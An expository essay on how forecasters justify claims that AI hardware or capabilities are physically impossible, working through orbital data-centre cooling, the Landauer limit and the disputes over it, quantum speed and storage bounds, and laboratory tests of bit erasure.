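# How claims of physical impossibility in AI forecasting are justified

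## What a claim of physical impossibility says

Something is physically impossible if the laws of nature rule it out. Philosophers also call this "nomically impossible". A perpetual-motion machine is the standard example. In forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), people make claims of physical impossibility about hardware, such as how much arithmetic a chip can do with a given amount of energy, and about capabilities, such as whether any machine could match a human scientist. These claims matter because anyone who accepts one can stop preparing for what it rules out.

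Claims of physical impossibility can be about a project or a capability. Several companies want to run AI chips on satellites, where sunlight is nearly constant. *AI space datacenters are literally impossible* (2025), a personal blog post, calls this "a physics and thermodynamics problem, not an engineering challenge" and gives it no chance in ten years or in a hundred. As for capabilities, the computer scientist Tim Dettmers argued in 2025 that artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do more or less all the work people do, will not happen because hardware is running into physical limits.

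A claim that something is physically impossible sounds like a statement about nature. But the person making it could mean that the laws of physics forbid it, that nobody could pay for it, that it won't arrive in time to matter, or just that they can't see a way to do it. The difference matters because each meaning calls for a different response. Cheaper rockets, for example, would address an objection about price but not one based on a law of physics.

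### Kinds of possibility

Something is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. A processor whose signals travel faster than light is logically possible, but a program that both halts and runs forever on the same input is not, and no discovery in physics could change that.

Metaphysical possibility is narrower and more disputed. It covers what could have been the case in the widest objective sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* (2007) describes this as whatever both logic and the natures of things allow. On most views that includes worlds with different laws of nature, so the faster-than-light processor still counts as possible. Roca-Royes's *Modality* (2023) discusses the thesis that a desk could not have come from a different piece of wood. If the thesis is right, it is metaphysically impossible for a chip that came from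 one silicon wafer to have come from another, although a chip exactly like it could have.

Something is nomically possible if it is compatible with the laws of nature. The processor is nomically impossible because relativity does not allow any signal to travel faster than light. But nobody knows the complete set of laws, and Gyenis (2025), in *Physical, Empirical, and Conditional Inductive Possibility*, points out that general relativity and the Standard Model of particle physics, taken strictly, contradict each other, so nothing is consistent with both. Philosophers of physics therefore tend to ask what is possible according to a particular theory. A forecaster's "impossible" is best read the same way, as "impossible if this theory is right about this case".

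Nomic possibility is also very permissive. Gyenis gives the example of a sleeping person who, according to quantum mechanics, has a nonzero probability of levitating over the bed two seconds from now. This is nomically possible, even though the probability is so small that nothing of the kind would occur in the whole history of the universe.

Something is practically impossible when it cannot be done with the given tools, money or time, even though no law of nature forbids it. For example, a machine that tested a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try every possible 128-bit encryption key. A task that is practically impossible with one set of tools may be possible with another.

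Roca-Royes defines a proposition as epistemically possible for a person if it is logically compatible with everything that person knows. For someone who has never looked up Nvidia's H200, a widely used AI chip, it may be epistemically possible that the chip's rated power is 300 watts. For an engineer who knows that the rating is 700 watts, it is not. People sometimes confuse epistemic possibility with nomic possibility. They conclude that something is compatible with the laws of nature because they can't think of an obstacle, or that it is incompatible because they can't think of a method, but both are poor evidence.

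On the standard picture, everything physically possible is also metaphysically possible, and everything metaphysically possible is also logically possible. Roca-Royes disagrees, arguing that laws of nature are generalisations that rarely mention individuals, so "Socrates is a dog" contradicts none of them. If it is nonetheless metaphysically impossible, then some things are physically possible but not metaphysically possible. Epistemic possibility does not fit this ordering, because a person who knows no relativity cannot rule out the faster-than-light processor.

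Adding a date to a claim of impossibility, as in "impossible by 2030", nearly always makes it a claim about rates, such as how fast people can build factories, lay power lines or launch rockets. Occasionally a law of nature sets the rate. For example, we could not get an answer before 2030 to a question sent today to a computer near the closest star, which is a little over four light years away. Far more often the rate depends on money and permission. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, forecasts that orbital data centres will probably not supply a meaningful share of computing before 2030, based on launch costs and the pace of rocket building. Regulators also cap SpaceX's Starship rocket at 145 launches a year, enough to lift perhaps half a gigawatt of data centre, but they could raise that cap at any time.

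### The form of the argument

Arguments for physical impossibility share a form, even when the people who make them leave most of it unstated:

1. Certain laws of nature hold.
2. Certain conditions hold, and the argument takes them as fixed.
3. Certain bridging assumptions connect the laws to the device or capability in question.
4. Together these entail that X does not happen.

Suppose someone wants a ceiling on how much computation can be done per unit of energy. AI computation is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. Energy is measured in joules, and a device that draws one watt uses one joule per second. A chip that performs a thousand trillion FLOP per second on 700 watts therefore performs about 1.4 trillion FLOP per joule (FLOP/J). The law in an argument for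 such a ceiling might be the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing one bit of information releases, and the condition might be the chip's temperature. Neither is expressed in FLOP, so to get a ceiling in FLOP/J, the arguer also has to assume how many bits one operation erases. This bridging assumption comes from a view of how chips work.

Laws of nature alone never establish that a particular object can't do something; one also needs facts about the object. Roca-Royes gives the example of Meteor 211, which no law of nature mentions. To derive that Meteor 211 is not approaching Earth at twice the speed of light, one must add that Meteor 211 exists. If the law has the form "anything of kind F lacks property G", one must also add that the object is of kind F. Forecasting requires many such additions. For example, a law about bodies at a certain temperature applies to a satellite only once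 somebody specifies the temperature and size of its radiator.

Each premise may be false. The theory may fail in the regime where the forecaster applies it. The conditions may change, or may hold only for the designs now on sale. The bridging assumption may be false of some machine that nobody has thought of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that once a modal argument is valid, the remaining question is how well its premises are justified. The argument justifies no more confidence in its conclusion than one has that all the premises are true, which is never more than one's confidence in the weakest. Someone who is 99.9% sure of the law, 95% sure of the conditions and 60% sure of the bridging assumption, and who treats the three as independent, should be about 57% sure that all three are true. If any of them is false, the argument does not show that X will fail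 to happen, though X might still fail to happen for some other reason.

Even if every premise is true, the laws exclude only the combination of X with the conditions and bridging assumptions. If those include facts that could change, such as the price of a rocket launch, the laws may allow X at another price. The argument establishes strict nomic impossibility only if the added premises hold as a matter of physical law or are part of the description of X.

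### Cooling a data centre in orbit

In November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved SpaceX's plan to launch up to one million data-centre satellites, a network called Starmind, according to the L.A. Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). In its filing, SpaceX plans to cool the satellites by radiating heat instead of using water, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Receives Government Approval to Launch Space Data Centers* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *FCC approves Elon Musk's 1-million-satellite 'Starmind' orbital data center plan* (2026) reports that SpaceX's first design carries 120 kilowatts of computing. A million satellites of that design would carry 120 gigawatts.

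Critics often say that data centers in space would have no way to get rid of their heat. Sidley wrote in *Crossed Wires* (2026) that in space "it is almost impossible to cool anything". Most AI runs on chips called graphics processing units (GPUs). Matthew Buckley, a theoretical physicist at Rutgers University, told The Intercept for *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Talking About Putting Data Centers in Space?* (2026), "If you put a GPU in space and powered it, it would melt."

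Set out in steps, the argument is that chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, that on Earth air or water carries the heat off, that orbit has neither, and that the heat therefore stays where it is. The first three steps are right. Vacuum is an excellent insulator, as the physics blog post nanoscale views' *Data centers in space make no sense to me* (2026) stresses, and a vacuum flask works for the same reason. The last step needs a bridging assumption, that heat has no other way out, and this assumption is false. Every warm body radiates. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power:

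P = εσAT⁴

Here A is the radiating area, T is the absolute temperature in kelvin, σ is a constant equal to 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power, and ε is the emissivity, which measures how well the surface radiates on a scale from 0 to 1. At 300 K (27 °C), a perfect radiator emits 459 watts per square metre, and a surface with an emissivity of 0.9 emits 413. A flat panel radiates from both faces, so each square metre of panel emits about 830 watts, and a one-gigawatt (one billion watt) data centre needs about 1.2 square kilometres of panel.

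That figure leaves out the heat the panel absorbs from the Sun and the Earth. If each square metre absorbs 200 watts, the area rises to 1.6 square kilometres. Full sunlight in orbit delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre, so a black panel at 300 K that faces the Sun squarely absorbs more heat than it radiates and cannot cool anything. It is correct to call that design physically impossible, but not a design whose panel is edge-on to the Sun or has a coating that reflects sunlight.

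A hotter panel can be smaller because the heat it radiates per unit area rises with the fourth power of its temperature. Going from 300 K to 343 K raises that output by about 70%. However, *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) notes that a higher radiator temperature shortens the chips' lifetime and makes them leak more current.

The post that calls orbital data centres literally impossible contains the same kind of calculation. It assumes 4,000 H200 chips, 2.24 megawatts of heat and a perfect one-sided radiator at 343 K, and gets a radiator area of 2,854 square metres, a square 53 metres on a side. It puts the radiator's cost at $2 million at most, out of a total of about $1.3 billion. By these figures, the radiator is physically possible and accounts for less than 0.2% of the cost. The rest is for chips, launches and repair missions.

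Estimates for whole spacecraft are larger than the one for the bare panel. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, puts the radiator for one megawatt of computing at 2,500 square metres. Starcloud, a startup, told The Intercept that it would use 16 square kilometres for a five-gigawatt station. The International Space Station sheds 70 kilowatts with 422 square metres, by Sidley's figures.

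| Case | Power | Radiator area | Watts per m² | Area for 1 GW at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Station (Sidley) | 70 kW | 422 m² | 166 | 6.0 km² |
| Starcloud's plan (The Intercept) | 5 GW | 16 km² | 313 | 3.2 km² |
| Spacecraft study (Turyshev) | 1 MW | 2,500 m² | 400 | 2.5 km² |
| One-sided radiator at 343 K (*AI space datacenters are literally impossible*) | 2.24 MW | 2,854 m² | 785 | 1.3 km² |
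| Two-sided panel at 300 K, no absorbed heat | 1 GW | 1.2 km² | 830 | 1.2 km² |

The highest and lowest rates differ by a factor of five, which is less than an order of magnitude. Sidley infers from the Station's radiators that one rack of GPUs needs 422 square metres of radiator. This assumes that future radiators will perform no better than those from the 1990s, which run much colder than a computer's radiators need to.

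The critics' remaining objections, about mass and cost, are much stronger. Turyshev estimates that the whole spacecraft would weigh 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt of computing. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, a spacecraft with one gigawatt of computing would weigh 40,000 tonnes and need about 270 Starship launches of 150 tonnes each. He calculates that building and launching it would have to cost no more than $250 to $1,000 a kilogram in total to compete with a data centre on the ground. The launch price alone on SpaceX's current Falcon 9 rocket is 3.4 to 13.5 times that.

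Forethought's estimate is more favorable. It assumes radiators that shed about 175 watts per kilogram, compared with 13 for the Space Station's, and puts cooling at only 2% to 5% of the total cost. The radiator figure deserves some suspicion because it is extrapolated from panels tested on the ground, and nobody has flown such radiators at anything close to the necessary scale. If radiator design does not improve at all, Forethought puts the extra cost at over $8 billion per gigawatt, on a total of roughly $48 billion, at a launch price of $250 per kilogram. That expense might well make the business unviable, but it would not make cooling physically impossible.

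Several of the critics also stop short of claiming that orbital data centres are physically impossible. Buckley also told The Intercept that GPUs in orbit could do the work of a data centre if someone spent enough, but that he could not see why anyone would. The verdict in nanoscale views covers only present or near-future technology. Tomaswick (2026), in *The Physics Wall Facing Orbital AI Data Centers*, says that the necessary technology will be a long time coming, which is a claim about how fast technology will develop. Angeris (2026), in *Cooling in space*, used the Stefan–Boltzmann law to examine whether cooling was a fundamental limit and concluded that it was not. There is already an example on a very small scale. Starcloud put an Nvidia H100, the H200's predecessor, into orbit in November 2025, and Sidley reports that the satellite cools itself by radiation.

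Philip Johnston, Starcloud's chief executive, told The Intercept that nothing in his company's plan violates the laws of physics. He is right, but this is weak support for the plan, because the levitating sleeper doesn't violate them either. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan* (2026) reports that SpaceX's authorisation lapses unless the company has a first satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035 and the full million by 2040. Whether SpaceX meets those dates depends heavily on how cheaply and how often Starship can fly.

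## Limits derived from physical law

Some physical limits apply to every computer, whatever its design, unlike the size of a radiator, which limits only one way of cooling one kind of machine. The general limits follow from thermodynamics, quantum mechanics and relativity. The best known is the Landauer limit, which the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961. It sets the minimum heat released when a computer erases a bit of information.

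### Deriving the Landauer limit

Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever its value was. The simplest memory for working out the energy this takes is a box that holds a single gas molecule, with a partition down the middle. The bit is 0 when the molecule is on the left and 1 when it is on the right. The box touches a heat bath, meaning surroundings so large that their temperature T stays the same when they absorb a little heat.

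An exact description of the box and its surroundings would give the position and velocity of every molecule. Physicists treat each such description as a point in an abstract space, called phase space, and measure a group of exact states by the volume it fills there. The limit then follows in five steps:

1. The halves of the box are equal, so the states that count as 0 fill the same volume as the states that count as 1.
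2. A single procedure has to turn both into 0. Using one procedure for 0s and another for 1s would require a record of which was which, and somebody would then have to erase the record.
3. The laws of motion preserve volume in phase space, a result called Liouville's theorem, and never merge two different states. After the erasure, the states that began as 0 and those that began as 1 therefore still fill twice the volume that either group filled alone.
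4. The memory now has room for only one of the two groups, because it has to be in the left half. The surroundings must make up the difference, so the volume of states open to them at least doubles.
5. Entropy is k ln W, where W is that volume and k is Boltzmann's constant, so doubling W adds k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain this much entropy by absorbing heat equal to T times k ln 2.

The heat Q released by one erasure therefore satisfies

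Q ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 K, the Landauer limit (kT ln 2) is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased. One joule is therefore enough to erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

The heat comes from the work of compressing a one-molecule gas. Removing the partition lets the molecule move through the whole box, and a piston then pushes in from the right until the molecule is confined to the left half. The gas has a pressure of kT/V, where V is the volume open to the molecule. Halving V takes work of kT ln 2, all of which passes into the bath as heat. The work is the same even if the molecule started on the left.

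### What the derivation assumes

Myrvold's *Shakin' All Over* (2020) proves a version of Landauer's limit from statistical mechanics and lists the proof's assumptions. The heat bath must start in thermal equilibrium and uncorrelated with the memory. Any auxiliary equipment must end in the state it began in, since it could otherwise absorb entropy and make erasure appear to release less heat than the limit requires.

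Landauer's limit on the heat released by erasing a bit holds only on average. Molecules move at random, so a single erasure can release less than kT ln 2. Myrvold quotes the physicist Leo Szilard, who compared nature to a casino where a gambler sometimes wins but no system guarantees a profit. Likewise, under the statistical form of the second law of thermodynamics, no cyclic process can, on average, turn heat from a single bath into work. An engineer could also design an eraser that releases almost no heat when erasing 0s, but it would then release more when erasing 1s.

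The derivation also depends on a coarse-grained description of the memory, which groups exact physical states into 0s and 1s and leaves out the rest. A bit disappears only under such a description. If we could follow every molecule, we would never see any information disappear, because different exact states stay different. In *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, Bennett (2011) builds this into his statement of the principle by separating the features of a computer that carry its data from all the others, such as the jiggling of its atoms. If the entropy of the data-carrying features falls, the entropy of everything else has to rise by at least as much.

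This grouping has a practical basis, because engineers build memories so that small disturbances don't turn 0s into 1s. But it means the limit applies only to bits that nobody can retrieve. Lloyd (2000) points out in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that a bit sent to another memory cell has only moved, so the computer does not yet have to release any heat for it.

If these premises hold, no machine can erase more than 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule at 300 K, on average over the long run. The theory behind this limit is about as well established as any in physics at ordinary temperatures. Nobody has built a device that reliably violates the second law, and experimenters have measured the heat from erasing single bits.

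Cooling the chip alone does not lower the minimum total energy per erasure. A memory at 3 K releases a hundredth as much heat per erasure as one at 300 K, but if the surroundings are at 300 K, a refrigerator has to pump that heat into them, and the work this takes brings the total back to at least the 300 K figure. Colder surroundings would lower that total. Bennett also notes that entropy can leave a computer in forms other than heat, for instance by scrambling the arrangement of something outside it, although computers normally shed it as heat.

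### Reversible computing

A computer can also avoid the heat released by erasing bits if it doesn't erase any. Ordinary logic gates erase information constantly. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from 00, 01 or 10, and the gate keeps no record of which. The Toffoli gate keeps this information by passing the first two of its three inputs through unchanged. It flips the third only if the first two are both 1, so if the third input is 0, the third output is the AND of the other two. A second pass through the gate restores all three original values. Toffoli gates are enough to build any logical function.

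A computer made of reversible gates would fill its memory with intermediate results, and erasing them would dissipate the energy that the gates were meant to save. In 1973 Bennett found a way to avoid this. The computer runs its program forwards, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the program backwards, which clears the intermediate results. Only the input and the answer remain. Bennett says that the reversible version need not take much more time or memory than the original.

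Reversible computing falls outside the Landauer limit. In Bennett's idealised models, the energy lost per step approaches zero as the machine runs more and more slowly. He cites the copying of DNA into RNA as a natural process that comes close to this, and engineers have built electronic circuits on the same principle. Some energy is still lost in practice, because a computer that makes errors has to discard them, and Lloyd puts this loss at kT ln 2 per erroneous bit.

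In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann speculated that every logical operation must dissipate at least kT ln 2 of energy. According to Lloyd, this turned out to be false. If so, von Neumann had the right amount of energy but wrongly assumed that it applied to every logical operation, when it applies only to erasing bits.

### Norton's objections

John Norton, a philosopher of physics at the University of Pittsburgh, thinks von Neumann was closer to the truth than those who corrected him. He has argued for more than two decades that Landauer's principle has no sound general proof and that researchers who build on it overlook something important.

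One of Norton's objections in *Too Good to Be True* (2026) is that Bennett's explanation of why Maxwell's demon fails is either circular or unsupported, a dilemma that he and John Earman posed in 1998. The demon is an imaginary being that sorts molecules so as to turn heat into work, in violation of the second law of thermodynamics. Bennett argued that it fails because it has to erase its memory, which by Landauer's principle releases a minimum amount of heat. If this explanation takes the second law for granted, it has already assumed that the demon fails. If it does not, it needs a new principle connecting information with heat, and nobody has given independent reasons to believe one.

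Bennett largely concedes this. He says the principle is in a sense "a straightforward consequence or restatement of the Second Law" and defends it as a teaching aid. The concession doesn't weaken the principle's use in forecasting. Circularity is a serious fault in an argument meant to explain why the second law is true, but forecasters only want to know what follows if the law is true.

Researchers also dispute whether the limit follows from the second law. Ladyman, Presnell and colleagues (2006) offered a proof by contradiction in *The Connection between Logical and Thermodynamic Irreversibility*. After the partition is inserted into the one-molecule box, a separate memory records which side the molecule is on. With that record, a piston can be inserted on the empty side, and the gas can push it back, doing kT ln 2 of work using heat from the bath. Everything except the memory is then back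 in its original state. If resetting the memory took less than kT ln 2 of work, the whole cycle would turn heat into work with no other effect, which the second law forbids.

Norton (2011), in *Waiting for Landauer*, replied that the steps in this proof already allow violations of the second law, so the contradiction can't be attributed to erasure below Landauer's limit. He also used these steps to build an eraser that dissipates nothing. It checks which side the molecule is on and shifts the molecule only if it is on the right. Ladyman and Robertson (2013), in *Landauer Defended*, answered that this eraser lets a bit control an operation on itself. A mechanism that checks the molecule and acts on the result must keep a record of it, and that record needs erasing. This seems right, and step 2 of the derivation above relies on the same point.

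Norton also objects that many derivations assign a memory an entropy based on how unsure we are of its contents. If a bit is 90% likely to be 0, the standard formula gives 0.33k instead of k ln 2, or about 0.69k. But uncertainty about a fixed bit is different from the motion of a molecule between two halves of a box, and only the motion is connected with heat. Norton notes that every erasure procedure in the literature produces k ln 2 of entropy, whatever probabilities one assigns to the bit. His own derivation, from volumes in phase space, gives k ln 2 for any memory whose two states have equal volumes. His objection therefore defeats a general formula about information but doesn't change the figure of 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

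His most important objection concerns thermal fluctuations, the random jostling that every small object undergoes. The usual theory treats molecular processes as though a gentle enough push could carry them from start to finish with almost no waste. Norton (2013), in *The End of the Thermodynamics of Computation*, argues that a fluctuation is likely to throw such a process back to where it began. A one-molecule gas, for example, can only support a piston so light that the piston's random jumps are as large as its average height. If a step creates entropy ΔS, the odds of finding the process in its final state instead of its initial one are

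P(final) / P(initial) = exp(ΔS / k)

On Norton's account, each step of a computation must create entropy to be likely to complete, even if it erases nothing. Creating k ln 2 of entropy gives odds of only 2 to 1 that the step completes. Odds of 20 to 1 take 3k, and 25k gives about 70 billion to 1. At 300 K, 25k of entropy corresponds to about 10⁻¹⁹ joules, 36 times the Landauer limit.

Ladyman and Robertson reply that a molecule crossing its box is normal behavior for a one-molecule gas, not a fluctuation, and that such a gas behaves like an ordinary gas when averaged over a long enough time. Norton (2013) replied that he could not see how this affected his result, and it is hard to see how it does. Myrvold's proof is a better response. It works with averages, so it does not ignore fluctuations, and it does not assume that any process is close to perfectly efficient. Myrvold also argues that,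 given enough time, the heat wasted inside the memory can be made arbitrarily small.

In *On Norton's "…Shook…" and Myrvold's "Shakin'…"*, Myrvold and Norton (2023) agree that their results are compatible, because Myrvold counts only the entropy created in the memory and its heat bath, while Norton also counts the entropy created by whatever drives the process from outside.

If Norton is right, the true minimum energy dissipated by computation is higher than Landauer's, so a ceiling on computation based on the Landauer limit still holds but is looser than it could be. The result is a problem for reversible computing, which was meant to get below the limit. It is unclear how serious the problem is, because Norton's minimum depends on the number of steps, not the number of bits, so a single clock pulse that drove a million gates at once might have to dissipate that energy only once.

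*Thermodynamical versus logical irreversibility* (2023) challenges Landauer's principle. It describes a memory with a two-to-one relation between logical and thermodynamic states, and claims that one can erase a bit in it almost reversibly by going slowly enough. If so, erasure is not always irreversible, but the principle's figure of kT ln 2 of heat per bit could still hold. Bennett already accepts that erasing a random bit can be reversible, because the bit's entropy moves into the surrounding heat bath along with kT ln 2 of heat.

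### Energy and speed

The Landauer limit concerns energy that a computer uses up. Quantum mechanics also limits how fast a computer can run given the energy it contains. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved this in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*. When a bit flips, the system that holds it goes from one state to another that a measurement can always tell apart from the first. According to the theorem, a system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy needs a time of at least

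t ≥ h / 4E

for such a change, where h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds.

*Spacetime foam* (2008) contains a short version of the proof. Any quantum state is a combination of states with definite energies Eₙ, each with a weight pₙ, and the weights add up to 1. The overlap between the state at the start and the state at time t is

S(t) = Σ pₙ exp(−2πi Eₙt / h)

It starts at 1 and falls to 0 when the two states become perfectly distinguishable. For any x of zero or more, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Setting x to 2πEₙt/h and averaging over the weights gives

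Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S

When S is 0, its real and imaginary parts are both 0, so 4Et/h must be at least 1.

Each joule a computer contains allows at most 6 × 10³³ operations per second. Dividing the energy among many processors does not change this limit, because each runs proportionally slower. Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, applied the limit to a one-kilogram, one-litre computer. By E = mc², a kilogram contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which gives a maximum of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

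To reach that figure, the computer would have to turn all of its mass into energy and use that energy for logic. Lloyd calculates that its memory would be at about 600 million kelvin and look like a thermonuclear explosion. Even at one error per ten billion operations, removing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun emits. If the matter stays as atoms, with one bit per nucleus and ordinary electromagnetic forces doing the logic, his estimate falls to about 10⁴⁰ operations per second.

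The Margolus-Levitin theorem uses only the basic rules of quantum mechanics, which experiments have confirmed extremely well. Lloyd reports that small quantum computers based on trapped atoms and nuclear spins already flip bits at the maximum speed for the tiny amount of energy involved in each flip. No experiment has come close to computing with all the energy in a kilogram of matter. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) shows that a state in which every possibility has some probability, as in anything warm, can never quite reach the limit. *Covariant versions of Margolus-Levitin Theorem* (2008) rejects Lloyd's way of extending the theorem to very strong gravity. Neither point weakens the upper limit for a one-kilogram laptop.

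More energy raises the physical limit on computation, and a better algorithm can make that limit irrelevant. Lloyd's later paper *Computational capacity of the universe* estimates that everything in the universe can have performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations since the beginning of time. A 512-bit encryption key has about 10¹⁵⁴ possible values, so no machine could have tried them all one by one. Doing so is physically impossible, whereas trying every 128-bit key is impossible only in practice. But a quantum search algorithm that Lov Grover published in 1996 needs roughly the square root of the number of possibilities, about 10⁷⁷ steps, which the laws of physics permit. The claim that no machine could find a 512-bit key by search therefore depends on the bridging assumption that it must try the values one by one.

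### Storage and delay

Under the Bekenstein bound, a sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most 2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits of information, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, this comes to 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Lloyd used the thermodynamics of hot radiation to estimate that such a kilogram could actually store far less, about 2 × 10³¹ bits.

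Jacob Bekenstein arrived at the bound by considering the entropy of black holes, which reach it exactly. The bound draws on both gravity and quantum mechanics, and physicists have no complete theory that combines the two and no experiments in the range where the bound would constrain a system. It is the least well tested of these limits. A designer who needs more storage than the bound allows can use a larger region or more energy, until the system collapses into a black hole.

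The speed of light sets a minimum delay on communication between the parts of a computer. A signal travels at most 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a message and reply between the two ends of a 100-metre data centre take at least about 0.7 microseconds. In that time, a chip running at two billion cycles per second completes more than 1,300 cycles. The limit follows from special relativity, which particle accelerators test every day. It rules out large machines whose parts all respond to one another instantly, but it does not limit the total amount of computing, because distant parts can work on separate pieces of a problem and communicate rarely. Designers can also shorten the delay by packing the parts more closely.

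### How far away the limits are

The H200, the AI chip from the earlier examples, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 700 watts, or 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per FLOP. It has 141 gigabytes of memory, about 10¹² bits. The table uses a mass of one kilogram for the chip, which is accurate enough for gaps this large.

| Limit | Value | Present chip | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margolus–Levitin, all mass used as energy | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations/s | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | about 10³⁵ |
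| Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter | 10⁴⁰ operations/s | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | about 10²⁵ |
| Bekenstein, one-litre sphere | 1.6 × 10⁴² bits | 10¹² bits | about 10³⁰ |
| Landauer at 300 K | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J per erased bit | 7 × 10⁻¹³ J per FLOP | 2 × 10⁸, divided by bits erased per FLOP |
| Speed of light across a 3 cm chip | 0.1 ns | 0.5 ns clock cycle | 5 |

A FLOP takes more than one elementary operation, but this hardly matters in the first two rows. Even if one FLOP took ten thousand elementary operations, the Margolus–Levitin limit would still be more than 10³¹ times the chip's speed, which is too high to constrain any forecast about AI in this century.

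Unlike most physical limits, the delay set by the speed of light is both very well established and close to what present hardware achieves. Chip designers already have to plan around it. But it limits how quickly a machine can respond, so a forecaster who wants to cap the total amount of computation needs a different limit.

Tighter upper limits on total computation require more assumptions. The limit of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second for a kilogram of mass assumes little beyond quantum mechanics. A limit of 10⁴⁰ also assumes that the machine is made of ordinary atoms. If the machine also draws 700 watts, sheds its heat at 300 K and erases at least one bit per operation, the Landauer limit lowers the maximum to 2.4 × 10²³. That is low enough to be relevant to forecasting, but erasing bits in every operation is a design choice, and a reversible computer would not do it.

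## Laboratory tests of the energy limit

Nobody tested the Landauer limit directly until about fifty years after Landauer proposed it. The heat from erasing one bit at room temperature is far too small for an ordinary thermometer to measure, so most experimenters calculate it from the motion of the memory. When the memory is a particle in water and a known force pushes it, the work done is the force times the distance the particle moves. Over a complete cycle, that work passes, on average, into the water as heat.

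Physicists state the results in units of kT, roughly the energy of random molecular motion at temperature T. The Landauer limit, kT ln 2, is 0.69 kT.

### Beads, magnets and a vortex

The first test came from Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics*. They held a glass bead two micrometres across in water, using a laser that switched between two points 10,000 times a second. The bead could rest in either of two wells 0.9 micrometres apart, with the left well standing for 0 and the right for 1. Erasure to 1 went as follows:

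1. The laser starts at high power. The energy barrier between the wells is then above 8 kT, and the bead would take about 3,000 seconds to hop over it by chance.
2. Over one second the laser dims and the barrier drops to 2.2 kT.
3. A motor moves the water past the laser, and the drag pushes the bead towards the right-hand well with steadily growing force.
4. The push stops, and the barrier rises again over one second.

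The bead should end on the right wherever it started. The experimenters typically averaged over more than 600 cycles, and as they made the push slower, the heat fell towards the limit. In a fuller account, *Information and thermodynamics* (2015), Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto fitted a curve to the measurements and got 0.72 kT for an infinitely slow erasure. Each measured average had an uncertainty of 0.15 kT.

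This experiment had two weaknesses. The bead ended in the wrong well at least 5% of the time, and unreliable erasure has a lower limit. If erasure succeeds with probability p, the limit becomes

kT [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

which is 0.49 kT at 95%. The experimenters dealt with this by averaging only the successful cycles, which is an approximation. They also did not measure the heat from lowering and raising the barrier. From simulations they put the part they had left out at 10% of the limit (the paper prints this as 0.7 kT, presumably a slip for 0.07).

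Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, avoided both problems. In their trap, a camera photographs a fluorescent particle 200 nanometres across, a computer estimates its position, and electrodes apply the force that a double well would exert there. The loop repeats every 10 milliseconds. Because the wells exist only in software, the experimenters could give them any shape, and they chose a barrier of 13 kT, high enough to stop the particle from hopping between wells by chance. Extrapolating to infinitely slow cycles, they found that full erasure would take 0.71 ± 0.03 kT of work.

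They also ran a control in which they lowered and raised the barrier in the same way but never tilted the wells. The particle then ended in either well at random, so it had two possible states both before and after the cycle, and no information was lost. The work was 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. This comparison makes the test the most convincing of the group, because it links the work needed for erasure to merging two states rather than to handling the particle.

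In *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits*, Hong, Lambson and colleagues (2014) used magnets less than 100 nanometres across, which are similar in principle to the bits on a hard disk and so much closer to computer hardware than beads in water. Each magnet points one of two ways along its long axis, representing 0 or 1. To erase the bit, a magnetic field across that axis removes the barrier between the two directions, and a second field along the axis then pushes the magnet to 1. The researchers calculated the energy lost by measuring the area enclosed by curves of magnetisation against field.

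Five trials averaged 6.09 ± 1.43 zeptojoules (a zeptojoule is 10⁻²¹ joules), or about 1.45 kT, roughly twice the limit. Hong and colleagues call this consistent with the limit to within two standard deviations, though by their own figures the gap is slightly more than two. A second set of runs, at temperatures from 300 to 400 K, gave 4.2 ± 0.9 zeptojoules, which is closer to the limit. The limit should rise by a third over that range, but the results varied too much between runs to show this. Hong and colleagues attribute the excess mainly to magnets misaligned by about one degree. The laser that read the magnets covered about 10,000 of them at once, so the result is an average over many bits. The journal version is *Experimental test of Landauer's principle in single-bit operations on nanomagnetic memory bits* (2016), and IEEE Spectrum also gives its result as about 6 zeptojoules.

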